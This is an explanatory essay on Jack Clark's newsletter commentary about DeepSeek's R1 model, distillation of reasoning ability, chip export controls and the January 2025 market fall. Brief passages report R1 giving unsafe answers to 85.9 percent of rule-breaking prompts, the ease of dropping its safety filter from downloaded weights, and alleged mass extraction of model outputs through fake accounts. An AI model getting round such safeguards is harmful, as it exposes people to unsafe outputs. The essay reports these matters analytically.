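# Jack Clark's commentary on DeepSeek, January to February 2025

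## Jack Clark, DeepSeek and the events of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download it, and in DeepSeek's own tests it performed about as well as o1, a similar model from the American company OpenAI. A week later US technology shares fell sharply, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value in a day.

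Two of the commentators work at Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with DeepSeek. Co-founder Jack Clark wrote about R1 in his newsletter, Import AI, and chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". Between them, they discussed the spread of reasoning ability, the size of the US lead over China, and the case for restricting chip sales. Both had a commercial stake in these issues, since Anthropic sells access to its models and does not let customers download them.

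### Clark and his newsletter

Clark was a technology journalist at The Register and then Bloomberg before moving in 2016 to OpenAI, where he became policy director. He was there in 2019 when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. He left to help found Anthropic in 2021. In *12 posts tagged "jack-clark"*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes the second thoughts about the GPT-2 decision that Clark published in 2024. Clark wrote that people who forecast AI risks are often right that something will happen, but have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how badly, and that this becomes a serious problem once they use the forecasts to justify policy. Willison adds that by then a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train from scratch. Clark's warning is relevant to his own writing about DeepSeek, because much of it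 is forecast.

Import AI usually comes out on a Monday. An issue has several items on recent papers and announcements and ends with a short science-fiction story. Most items have a headline, a one-line gloss between ellipses, a few paragraphs on who built what and how well it worked (with long quotations from the paper), and then a paragraph headed "Why this matters", where Clark gives his own view. In *Import AI 396*, Clark reported that Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in 2025. He compared this with the $10 billion cost of the James Webb space telescope. Under "Why this matters", he concluded that private companies, not governments, were building a technology of strategic importance.

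Readers can check the first part of such an item against the paper it describes, but the last paragraph is opinion, written to a weekly deadline and often based on a single result. Willison says he tends to ignore grand predictions from AI companies that are raising money and lobbying, but he makes a partial exception for Clark because of the newsletter.

### DeepSeek-V2 and the chip restrictions

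DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research. The fund had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for its trading business before the United States restricted their sale.

Clark was writing about DeepSeek long before R1, and in May 2024 he led *Import AI 372* with DeepSeek-V2. The model has 236 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 21 billion of them to predict each piece of text, which makes it cheap to run. This design is called "mixture of experts". On a hard mathematics test V2 scored 43.6 percent, against 42.2 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The engineering seems to have impressed Clark more than this narrow lead. DeepSeek had found a way to shrink the memory that the model needs while it generates text, and had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs on Nvidia's chips. For the rewriting,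 Clark wrote, the company had managed to hire some "inscrutable wizards" who understand CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult programming system.

Under "Why this matters" he predicted that, despite US limits on chips, "Made in China" would be a thing for AI models, as it already was for electric cars and drones. He gave no date for this and no way to test it. Still, it shows that he took DeepSeek seriously eight months before investors did. The policy analyst Dean Ball also first wrote about DeepSeek in May 2024, and in January 2025 he complained about people who thought it had come from nowhere.

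The limits Clark mentioned are export controls, US rules on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The first main round dates from 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a degraded version of its H100 chip. The policy analyst Gregory Allen explained in *Written Testimony*, to a committee of the US House of Representatives, that Nvidia developed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the rules. DeepSeek trained V2 on H800s.

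In October 2023 the government extended the limits to the H800, and Nvidia released another chip, the H20. A further round in December 2024 restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, but the H20 stayed legal. It is weaker for training models but still very capable at running them, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*. In mid-January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a licensing system for chip exports to most of the world, with compliance due from May.

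### What V3 and R1 are

DeepSeek released V3, the successor to V2, in late December 2024. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* gives the same date for the technical paper. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time. Like V2, it is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters.

Nearly all the computation went into pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Fine-tuning followed, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the first reactions at the end of the year in *DeekSeek v3 The Six Million Dollar Model*. He judged V3 the best open model available, plausibly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o but not as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The six million dollars in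 his title is roughly the cost DeepSeek reported for the final training run, and it excludes many other costs.

Specialists admired V3, but Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* explains that it was an attempt to catch up with GPT-4, and that the leading edge had since moved to reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. More steps take more computation while the model is answering, which researchers call test-time compute to distinguish it from the computation used for training. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and Clark noted in Import AI 395 that the version with the best score on one test used 170 times as much compute as the low-scoring version. He expected faster progress in 2025 than in 2024 because developers could now combine test-time compute with better pretrained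 models.

R1 is V3 with further training of this sort. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Mowshowitz, who went through the technical paper in *On DeepSeek's r1*, reports that DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a set format, and did not grade the content of the thinking except to check that it kept to one language. An earlier version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's further training with a small number of worked examples.

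DeepSeek's paper reports that R1 performs about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks. Mowshowitz rated it slightly below o1 but considered its price a strong point in its favor. A million tokens (word fragments) of output cost about $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1. R1 also displays its chain of thought, whereas OpenAI had chosen to hide o1's.

DeepSeek released R1 with six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It made them by training existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on R1's outputs. DeepSeek had also used distillation on V3. A passage from the V3 paper that Willison quotes describes distilling reasoning ability into V3 from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". DeepSeek therefore had a working reasoning model in-house before it released V3, and R1 took longer to build than the four weeks between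 the two releases suggest.

### The order of events

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, though some commentary from the following week dates it to Wednesday the 22nd. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published on the 21st, confirms the earlier date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Import AI 372 leads with DeepSeek-V2 |
| 23 December 2024 | Import AI 395 comes out, with no DeepSeek item |
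| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Import AI 396 comes out, with no DeepSeek item |
| 27 January 2025 | Import AI 397 comes out; Nvidia's shares fall about 17 percent |
| 28 January 2025 | Willison quotes a short post by Clark on R1 |
| 29 January 2025 | Amodei publishes "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" |
| 3 February 2025 | Import AI 398 comes out |
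| 10 February 2025 | Import AI 399 comes out |

DeepSeek released V3 during a four-week break in the newsletter, and R1 on the day issue 396 came out. V3 therefore never got its own item, and Clark first discussed it in issue 397, as the model R1 was built on. He may have posted about it on X in the meantime, but no such post has been found, and Mowshowitz's review of 31 December quotes many posts from X but none by Clark. His opinion of V3 before R1 appeared is unknown.

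After R1's release, Clark (2025) wrote in the headline of *Import AI 397* that DeepSeek meant "AI proliferation is guaranteed". Proliferation is the spread of a capability to so many people that nobody can withdraw it. The next morning, Willison reproduced a short post in which Clark made the same point in different words. That text is not in the newsletter, so Clark presumably wrote it on X.

A week later, in *Import AI 398*, Clark discussed a reasoning model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, and remarked in passing that the response to DeepSeek had been "a bit overhyped". In *Import AI 399*, Clark (2025) returned to proliferation with a new example. The headline subjects of *Import AI 400* (Clark, 2025) were distillation, chip code and very large chips, and its title did not mention DeepSeek.

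Amodei's essay, by contrast, is a single argument about policy. Willison (2025), who linked to it the day it came out, was struck that Amodei never mentions that DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Clark's argument in issue 397 depends on that fact.

### The market fall of 27 January

Nvidia closed about 17 percent lower that Monday. Charles Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, puts the fall at 18 percent and the loss of market value at $589 billion. The wider market fell much less. While trading was still going on, Mowshowitz reported in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* that Nvidia was down 11 percent, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index 2.5 percent and the S&P 500 1.7 percent.

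Most people explained the fall by the low cost of DeepSeek's models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes it to the reported $5.6 million cost of training V3 and the low price of R1. The reasoning was that if a Chinese company could match GPT-4 for so little money, American companies had been buying far more chips than they needed and would soon buy fewer.

The timing is a problem for this explanation, because DeepSeek had published its training figure a month before and R1 a week before, and neither had moved the market. The journalist Shakeel Hashim thought the delay showed that markets are not efficient. Mowshowitz thought the new element was DeepSeek's phone app, which had come out on 11 January and reached first place in Apple's US store over the weekend. When it had only just entered the top ten, it was already getting about 300,000 downloads a day, as many as Anthropic's Claude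 app had received in the whole previous month. It was free and had no advertising, and users enjoyed reading its chain of thought as it worked. Amodei also suspected that the visible chain of thought was a main reason for the attention. The app spread news that specialists already had to everyone else. Mowshowitz thought mood and momentum accounted for the rest of the fall, helped by investors who had bought Nvidia shares with borrowed money and had to sell as the price dropped.

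Many people in the industry thought investors had the economics backwards. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the Jevons paradox, the idea that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may find so many new uses for it that total consumption rises. Mowshowitz expected the same for Nvidia's chips and bought more Nvidia shares that day. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek but called the outside response overblown, especially about cost. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted in *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday*, Chen said OpenAI now had two places to use compute, pretraining and reasoning, and intended to push hard on both.

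Nadella and Chen were defending their own companies' spending, so their word alone is weak evidence. But some early data supported them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the price of renting an H100 had risen sharply after V3 came out and had not fallen after R1.

The other price movements that day support different explanations. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post said US electricity companies fell 20 to 28 percent, which fits a belief that there would be fewer data centres to power. But the same reader noted that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, lost less than many other AI-related shares, although a drop in demand for chips should have hit it hard. Bitcoin fell 5.4 percent in 24 hours for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek. Some investors were probably just selling whatever had risen most. The fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence about what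 R1 could do or what it cost to make.

Clark covers DeepSeek in the fifth item of issue 397, without mentioning share prices. The number in the R1 paper that caught his attention was the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used to turn other companies' models into reasoning models.

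## The proliferation argument: 800,000 samples to make a reasoning model

Issue 397 opens with a short essay on curiosity. Clark had found that he could give Claude blunt requests in shorthand and still get what he wanted. He concluded that technical skill with AI systems was losing its value, and that the people who gained most would be those curious enough to try a lot of things. He thought this was unfair because some people have far more curiosity than others and few get much help in developing it. The DeepSeek item, four items later, also describes a barrier coming down, in this case for people who build models.

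Clark noted that R1 broadly matches o1 and challenges the idea of a large Western lead. (Two days later Amodei called many claims of this kind greatly overstated.) But Clark thought people were missing a point buried in DeepSeek's paper, that fine-tuning on the right 800,000 samples could convert "pretty much any LLM" into a reasoning model. The short post that Willison quoted the next morning makes only this point. In it Clark called the number of samples the most surprising part of R1 and predicted that people would use R1 to produce samples for converting other models.

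### How DeepSeek made the samples

The samples came out of R1's own training, which Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They started from V3-Base, which is V3 after pretraining and before any fine-tuning. To make R1-Zero, they had the model write 16 answers to each question. A program scored each answer for correctness and format, and the training method then compared it with the other 15:

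advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are right and all 16 keep to the format, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method doesn't need the second large model that older methods use to predict how well an answer will turn out. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. AIME is an exam for strong American high-school mathematics students, and the 2024 papers have 30 problems in all.

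R1 itself took four more stages:

1. The team collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's answers, kept the correct and readable ones, and had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a clearer style. They fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They had this intermediate model answer a large set of questions several times each and threw out the wrong or messy answers. They added general material such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of it from V3's own fine-tuning data. This made the set of 800,000 samples, and they fine-tuned V3-Base on it.
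4. A last round of reinforcement learning, partly for helpfulness and harmlessness, produced R1.

On AIME 2024, the model scored 59.0 after the first of these stages, then 74.0, 78.1 and 79.8. The third score supports Clark's reading, because the model at that stage was V3-Base after ordinary fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, and it was already within two points of the finished R1.

Clark wrote "800lk tokens" in his headline, which has a typo and the wrong unit, but he correctly referred to samples in the text below it. Each sample is a question with its chain of thought and answer. A later revision of the paper gives the exact number as 804,745 samples, with an average length of 5,355 tokens. That makes about 4.3 billion tokens, which is more than 5,000 times the figure in the headline but still very little compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3-Base.

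About a fifth of the samples have nothing to do with reasoning. The revised paper lists 395,285 on mathematics, 211,129 on code, about 20,500 on science and logic, and 177,812 on general subjects. Clark's figure of 800,000 samples of good reasoning, given in his short post, is therefore too high by more than a quarter. Correcting it would strengthen his argument, which is that few samples are enough. Guo and colleagues estimate that, once the intermediate model existed, creating the samples took only 5,000 hours on H800 chips, or about $10,000.

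### What the samples did for other models

DeepSeek made the six distilled models by training each Qwen or Llama model on the samples two or three times, without reinforcement learning. The scores below are DeepSeek's own. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions, and Codeforces is a rating from programming contests. The number in each distilled model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

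| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 2029 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 1820 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 1633 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 1691 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 1481 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 1189 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 1205 |
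| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 954 |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 759 |

Clark wrote that the distilled models beat o1-mini on MATH-500 and that the two largest approach it on Codeforces. He is right about Codeforces, but only four of the six models beat o1-mini on MATH-500. The Llama 8B scores slightly below it, and the Qwen 1.5B scores well below it. The three smallest models are also far behind o1-mini on Codeforces.

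Small differences in AIME scores mean little. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated runs of the distilled Qwen 32B on the 2024 problems, with single runs scoring anywhere from 60 to 80 and an average of about 71, close to DeepSeek's figure. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives 52.3 for the 7B model, also close to DeepSeek's figure.

AIME 2026 is a harder check because the exam did not exist when DeepSeek trained the models. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the distilled Qwen 7B scores 43.1 on AIME 2026, and the Qwen model DeepSeek built it from scores 0.2. Part of that gap probably exists because models without fine-tuning do badly on exams. An ordinary Qwen chat model scored 12.3 on the 2024 AIME problems in *A Sober Look*. Even so, most of the gain must be real, and memorized answers cannot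 explain it.

### The argument about control

Clark drew his conclusion for policy under "Why this matters". Set out in order, the argument has three premises:

1. With fewer than a million samples from a model that already reasons, a developer can turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.
2. R1 gives such samples to anyone, because it shows its chain of thought and anyone can download it.
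3. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copies.

From these he concluded that limits on chips and hidden chains of thought no longer keep reasoning ability in a few hands.

He also wrote that anyone who wanted to control AI systems would have to control the platforms that serve them, as well as basic resources such as compute and electricity. Limits on chips make it expensive to train a strong model, but they don't stop a customer from opening an account with an AI company, putting thousands of questions to its best model and saving the replies. If the replies include the chain of thought, and a few hundred thousand of them are enough to train a rival, customers can get through the company's website the capabilities that the chip limits are meant to protect. OpenAI had reduced this risk by hiding o1's chain of thought, and a company can also shut down accounts that ask for too much.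 Clark called the release of R1 a "one-way ratchet" and judged that the model had made such controls "moot", because neither measure works on a model that people run on their own machines.

He added that DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning method, so developers could produce samples without R1. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that this is much harder. Qwen 32B scored 47.0 on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6 after distillation. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models produced no meaningful improvement. These results fit Clark's view that a strong model's chains of thought are "the really valuable stuff".

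Clark does not name the harm he has in mind, and he ends by congratulating DeepSeek on its boldness. The safety tests in the R1 paper suggest what the third premise could mean in practice. When Guo and colleagues used prompts designed to trick models into breaking their rules, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time. With DeepSeek's separate filtering system, the figure was 4.3 percent. People who download the weights do not have to use the filter, and DeepSeek cannot add it to their copies later.

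The second premise overstates how new R1 was. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking was already returning its chain of thought to paying developers. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen team, had been available since November 2024, and another group had used its answers to train a reasoning model called Sky-T1 before R1 came out. R1 was a far better source of training data, however, scoring 79.8 on AIME 2024 compared with QwQ's 50.0.

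### SYNTHETIC-1 and "recursive development"

DeepSeek released the distilled models but apparently not the samples, as a commenter on *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* pointed out. In the revised paper, DeepSeek promises to publish them, but "xxx" appears where the address should be. Outsiders who wanted to repeat the work therefore had to make their own samples with R1.

Prime Intellect, a startup that works on distributed AI training, did so within weeks. In issue 399, Clark reported that its free dataset, SYNTHETIC-1, had 1.4 million tasks with reasoning generated by R1, including 777,000 mathematics problems, 313,000 open-ended science and engineering questions, and 144,000 coding problems. Many came with a way to check the answer, such as tests for a program. Clark wrote that Prime Intellect had "proved this out", referring to his prediction in issue 397.

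SYNTHETIC-1 proves part of the argument, because an outside company with no special access to DeepSeek produced more samples than DeepSeek used and gave them away. But Clark's item doesn't show that these samples can make a reasoning model, since it has no scores for anything trained on them.

Clark went further under the heading "recursive development is here", describing a loop in which a company releases a strong model, other people use it to generate better training data, and the data goes into stronger and more widely available models, which can generate data in turn. DeepSeek had already run a similar loop in-house, using R1-Zero's answers to help train the intermediate model and that model's answers to help train R1. Clark claimed that the loop now ran in public, across companies and countries, and he expected progress to speed up as a result.

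For the loop to compound, though, each new model has to improve on the old one, and copying R1's answers does not obviously achieve that. One way to do better is to keep only the answers that pass a check. DeepSeek's intermediate model scored 74.0 on AIME 2024, and V3-Base scored 78.1 after fine-tuning on the answers that passed DeepSeek's filter. Another way is to follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek left for others to try. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists Skywork-OR1, which began as the distilled Qwen 32B. After reinforcement learning it scored 79.7 on AIME 2024, level with R1 at about a twentieth of the size. This is good evidence that outsiders could catch up with R1 in mathematics by building on its outputs, but weaker evidence for a loop that keeps accelerating, because the model only matched R1, and on one kind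 of problem.

### What s1 proves

The other example in issue 399 cut the number of samples from 800,000 to 1,000. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on each. They removed badly formatted questions, then any that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already answer. From the remaining 24,496 they picked 1,000 across 50 fields, favoring those on which Gemini had reasoned at length. Fine-tuning Qwen 32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

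The researchers also used budget forcing while the model was answering. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software replaces the stop signal with the word "Wait", and the model often goes back and finds a mistake. The Qwen model originally scored 26.7 on AIME 2024. Training on the thousand samples raised its score to 50.0, and budget forcing raised it to 56.7.

The choice of samples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand chosen at random gave a score of 36.7, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 and took 394 chip-hours. Clark's headline ("1,000 samples to make a reasoning model") therefore leaves out the work of generating and sorting the other 58,000.

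The model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from the thousand solutions, since only 53.6 percent of them were correct by the team's own grading. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed Qwen to large amounts of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates it". If they are right, s1 shows that a reasoning ability can be brought out cheaply after someone else has paid for the pretraining. That is enough for Clark's argument as long as companies keep releasing strong base models, but it gives no reason to think that a group without one could get very far.

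Clark acknowledged that s1 did not come near R1 or o1, but said the point of the research was the simple recipe. He left open how much the quality of the chains of thought matters. A week after releasing s1, the team had R1 redo the reasoning for the same 1,000 questions and trained the model again. Without budget forcing, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 50.0. In the same comparison, DeepSeek's own distilled Qwen 32B, trained on 800 times as many samples, scored 49.6. The 49.6 was probably an unlucky run, since *Evaluation is All You Need* reports an average of about 57. Still, changing the source of the samples helped more than using 59 times as many had. The team also tried Claude 3.7 as the source and got worse results than with R1.

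This supports issue 397 better than s1 itself does. The original samples came from Gemini, a closed model, and Google could have stopped the team by hiding the chain of thought, whereas DeepSeek could not have stopped anyone from making the second set.

### What distillation does not pass on

Clark says in one place that the starting model can be "pretty much any LLM" and in another that it can be "any other sufficiently powerful base model". DeepSeek's results favor the second version, since the same 800,000 samples took Qwen 32B to 72.6 on AIME 2024 but Qwen 1.5B only to 28.9. Small models also seem to need more samples. Bespoke Labs trained a Qwen 32B model on 17,000 samples from R1 and reported 63.3, but the small model in its series scored only 20.3 when retested in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, well below DeepSeek's distilled 7B. That comparison is not quite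 fair, because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics.

The model that generates the samples also sets a soft limit on the model trained on them. The s1 model scored 56.7 on AIME 2024, just under the 60.0 of the Gemini model that generated its training samples. Skywork-OR1 shows that reinforcement learning can close the gap between a distilled model and R1. DeepSeek's team nevertheless concluded that advancing beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation spreads an ability that some model already has, and it works best in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's samples come from those two fields.

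Using a reasoning model also takes chips, and more of them than using an ordinary model. DeepSeek's sample instructions for running R1 assume 16 H800s. On a set of recent competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's entire responses averaged 711 tokens and it solved far fewer problems. Clark seems to accept the general point. Later in 2025, Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'* reported him saying that a shortage of computing power was the main thing holding DeepSeek back.

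Distilled models weaken this objection but do not remove it. The 7B model has about a hundredth of R1's parameters, so one person can run it on modest hardware. But a company with millions of users, or a government that wants thousands of copies working at once, still needs a great many chips. Clark's argument is therefore much stronger about who can have a reasoning model than about who can use one on a large scale, and he does not separate the two in issue 397.

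### The dispute over copying American models

If samples from a strong model are so valuable, DeepSeek may have taken some itself. In early 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling o1 in breach of the terms of service and threatened to treat this as theft. *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, a commentary from the same days, treated the complaint as funny and said OpenAI could do nothing about it. In issue 399, Clark wrote that DeepSeek "is widely thought" to have trained partly on chains of thought from o1. He gave no evidence, and the claim fits poorly with his remark two weeks earlier that OpenAI had made such training harder by hiding those chains.

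The revised R1 paper has a partial answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not deliberately include such material. They also repeated their method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, the month before the first version of o1, and so could not have been trained on o1's output. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on AIME 2024 to 22.3, compared with 7.9 for the ordinary chat version. This shows that the method can work without o1, but there is only DeepSeek's own account of what it did with V3 and R1.

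In 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation on a larger scale, in a report on "distillation attacks" by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, a list of links kept by the writer Gwern, summarizes the charge as more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with all three companies.

DeepSeek's share was apparently small. Readers of Interconnects discussed a figure of 150,000 samples, under 1 percent of the total, though one reader wondered whether DeepSeek had hidden the rest better. The 150,000 samples are almost nothing compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but they are 150 times what s1 used and nearly a fifth of the set used to train the distilled models. By Clark's reasoning, they could have helped a lot, depending on what DeepSeek asked.

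If Anthropic's account is accurate, it supports Clark's remark that control has to cover the platforms. It also suggests that "moot" was too strong a word. Chinese companies could already use R1 and its successors for free, so they would have had little reason to run thousands of fake accounts unless Claude's answers were better than those of any model they could download. R1's release put reasoning at its level permanently beyond anyone's control, but companies with stronger models still had something to protect.

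## How far behind was DeepSeek?

How much American companies had left to protect depended on how far ahead they were. In January 2025 many commentators judged that lead by the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. That was the cost of one training run. It doesn't measure what DeepSeek spent as a company or how many months its models trailed the best American ones. In spring 2025 Benzinga was still writing that DeepSeek claimed to have built R1 for $5.6 million, although the figure is for V3 and leaves out R1's reasoning training.

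### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. Pretraining took 2,664,000 hours on H800 chips. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the fine-tuning at the end only 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Mowshowitz pointed out in *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday* that DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, not on rented chips, and that the cluster cost far more than $5.5 million to put together. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the $5.5 million figure "misleading" because it omits research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data. These are large omissions for any AI company. Amodei explained that developers have many more chips than they use for their headline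 models, and that they use the rest to work out ideas and for runs that need more than one try.

The financial analyst Dan Ives went further and called the number "likely a fictional story". He was probably wrong. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Amodei also took the figure at face value, though he noted that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

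Amodei guessed that the AI chips DeepSeek reportedly owned had cost about $1 billion, some 180 times the price of the V3 training run. He concluded that the company's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. He was relying on a press report he could not confirm, but even a fraction of $1 billion would rule out the popular story of a $6 million company matching rivals that spend billions. That story compared the cost of a single DeepSeek training run with its rivals' entire budgets.

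### Why Amodei expected cheap models

Amodei argues in the first half of his essay that a model like V3 was due at about this time and price. He starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers put more computation into training them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

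Better designs, code and chips shift this curve. An improvement that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40 percent for $5 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds small gains, sometimes a doubling, and occasionally a tenfold gain. Because a smarter model is worth so much to these companies, they spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model. In 2020 his team estimated that such ideas cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 1.68 a year. His guess for 2025, which also includes hardware and efficiency, was about 4.

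Developers also occasionally find a new kind of training to scale up. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began using reinforcement learning to produce chains of thought, and every company was still spending little on it. Amodei wrote that at that early stage, raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million is enough for huge gains.

### The eightfold calculation

Amodei used the second of these ideas to work out what V3 should have cost compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were trained roughly a year earlier. If costs fell fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have been three to four times cheaper. V3 was worse than those models, by a factor of about two on the scaling curve in his estimate, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. (In his coding example, a factor of two is worth about six points.) Four times two is eight, so he said it would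 be "totally normal" for a model like V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models.

He then compared this loosely with the real ratio, because Anthropic has not disclosed what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. He said only "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, less than the trend predicts. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The verdict depends on his guesses. Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before the essay and V3 in November and December, so by his dates the two were 7 to 10 months apart. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model becomes only 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper in that time. The factor of two is also doubtful for GPT-4o, since SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* gives V3 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5 on a scale where 100 is the best result of the period. The table shows how much the American model must have cost,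 under different assumptions, for V3 to beat the trend.

| Yearly fall in cost | Months between models | How much weaker V3 was | Expected ratio | V3 beats the trend if the US model cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12 | 2× | 8.0 | $45 million |
| 4× | 10 | 2× | 6.3 | $35 million |
| 4× | 7 | 2× | 4.5 | $25 million |
| 4× | 12 | no weaker | 4.0 | $22 million |
| 1.68× | 12 | 2× | 3.4 | $19 million |

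"A few" tens of millions could fall on either side of most of these lines. Readers didn't know the real number, as Amodei did, so they had to take his word for the conclusion. His broader point still holds, because V3 was not hundreds of times cheaper than Claude under any of these assumptions.

Meta did publish its training time, and that comparison favors DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours, on better chips, and performed comparably to V3 or worse. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took. Llama 3.1 was released only five months earlier, and the trend would predict a factor of less than two over that time. Most of the difference probably comes from the design, since Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token and V3 uses only 37 billion, also a ratio of 11. V3 was therefore a big step beyond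 the best open American model. We can't tell whether it was also a step beyond the closed ones, because their developers don't publish how many of the same techniques they already had.

### The lag in months

Amodei estimated the lag from the same dates. He described V3 as close to the performance of American models "7-10 months older", and added that Sonnet was still notably ahead, especially in real-world coding. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives an outside estimate within that range. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and finds V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, a closed model released 9.8 months earlier.

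R1 was much closer to its rivals. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model with an equal or better score was first on sale to when the open model's weights became public. By this method R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview, which was released on 12 September 2024. The two estimates use different versions of the Artificial Analysis scores, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, DeepSeek seems to have cut its lag from nine or ten months to a little over four within a month, by adding reinforcement learning to a model it already had.

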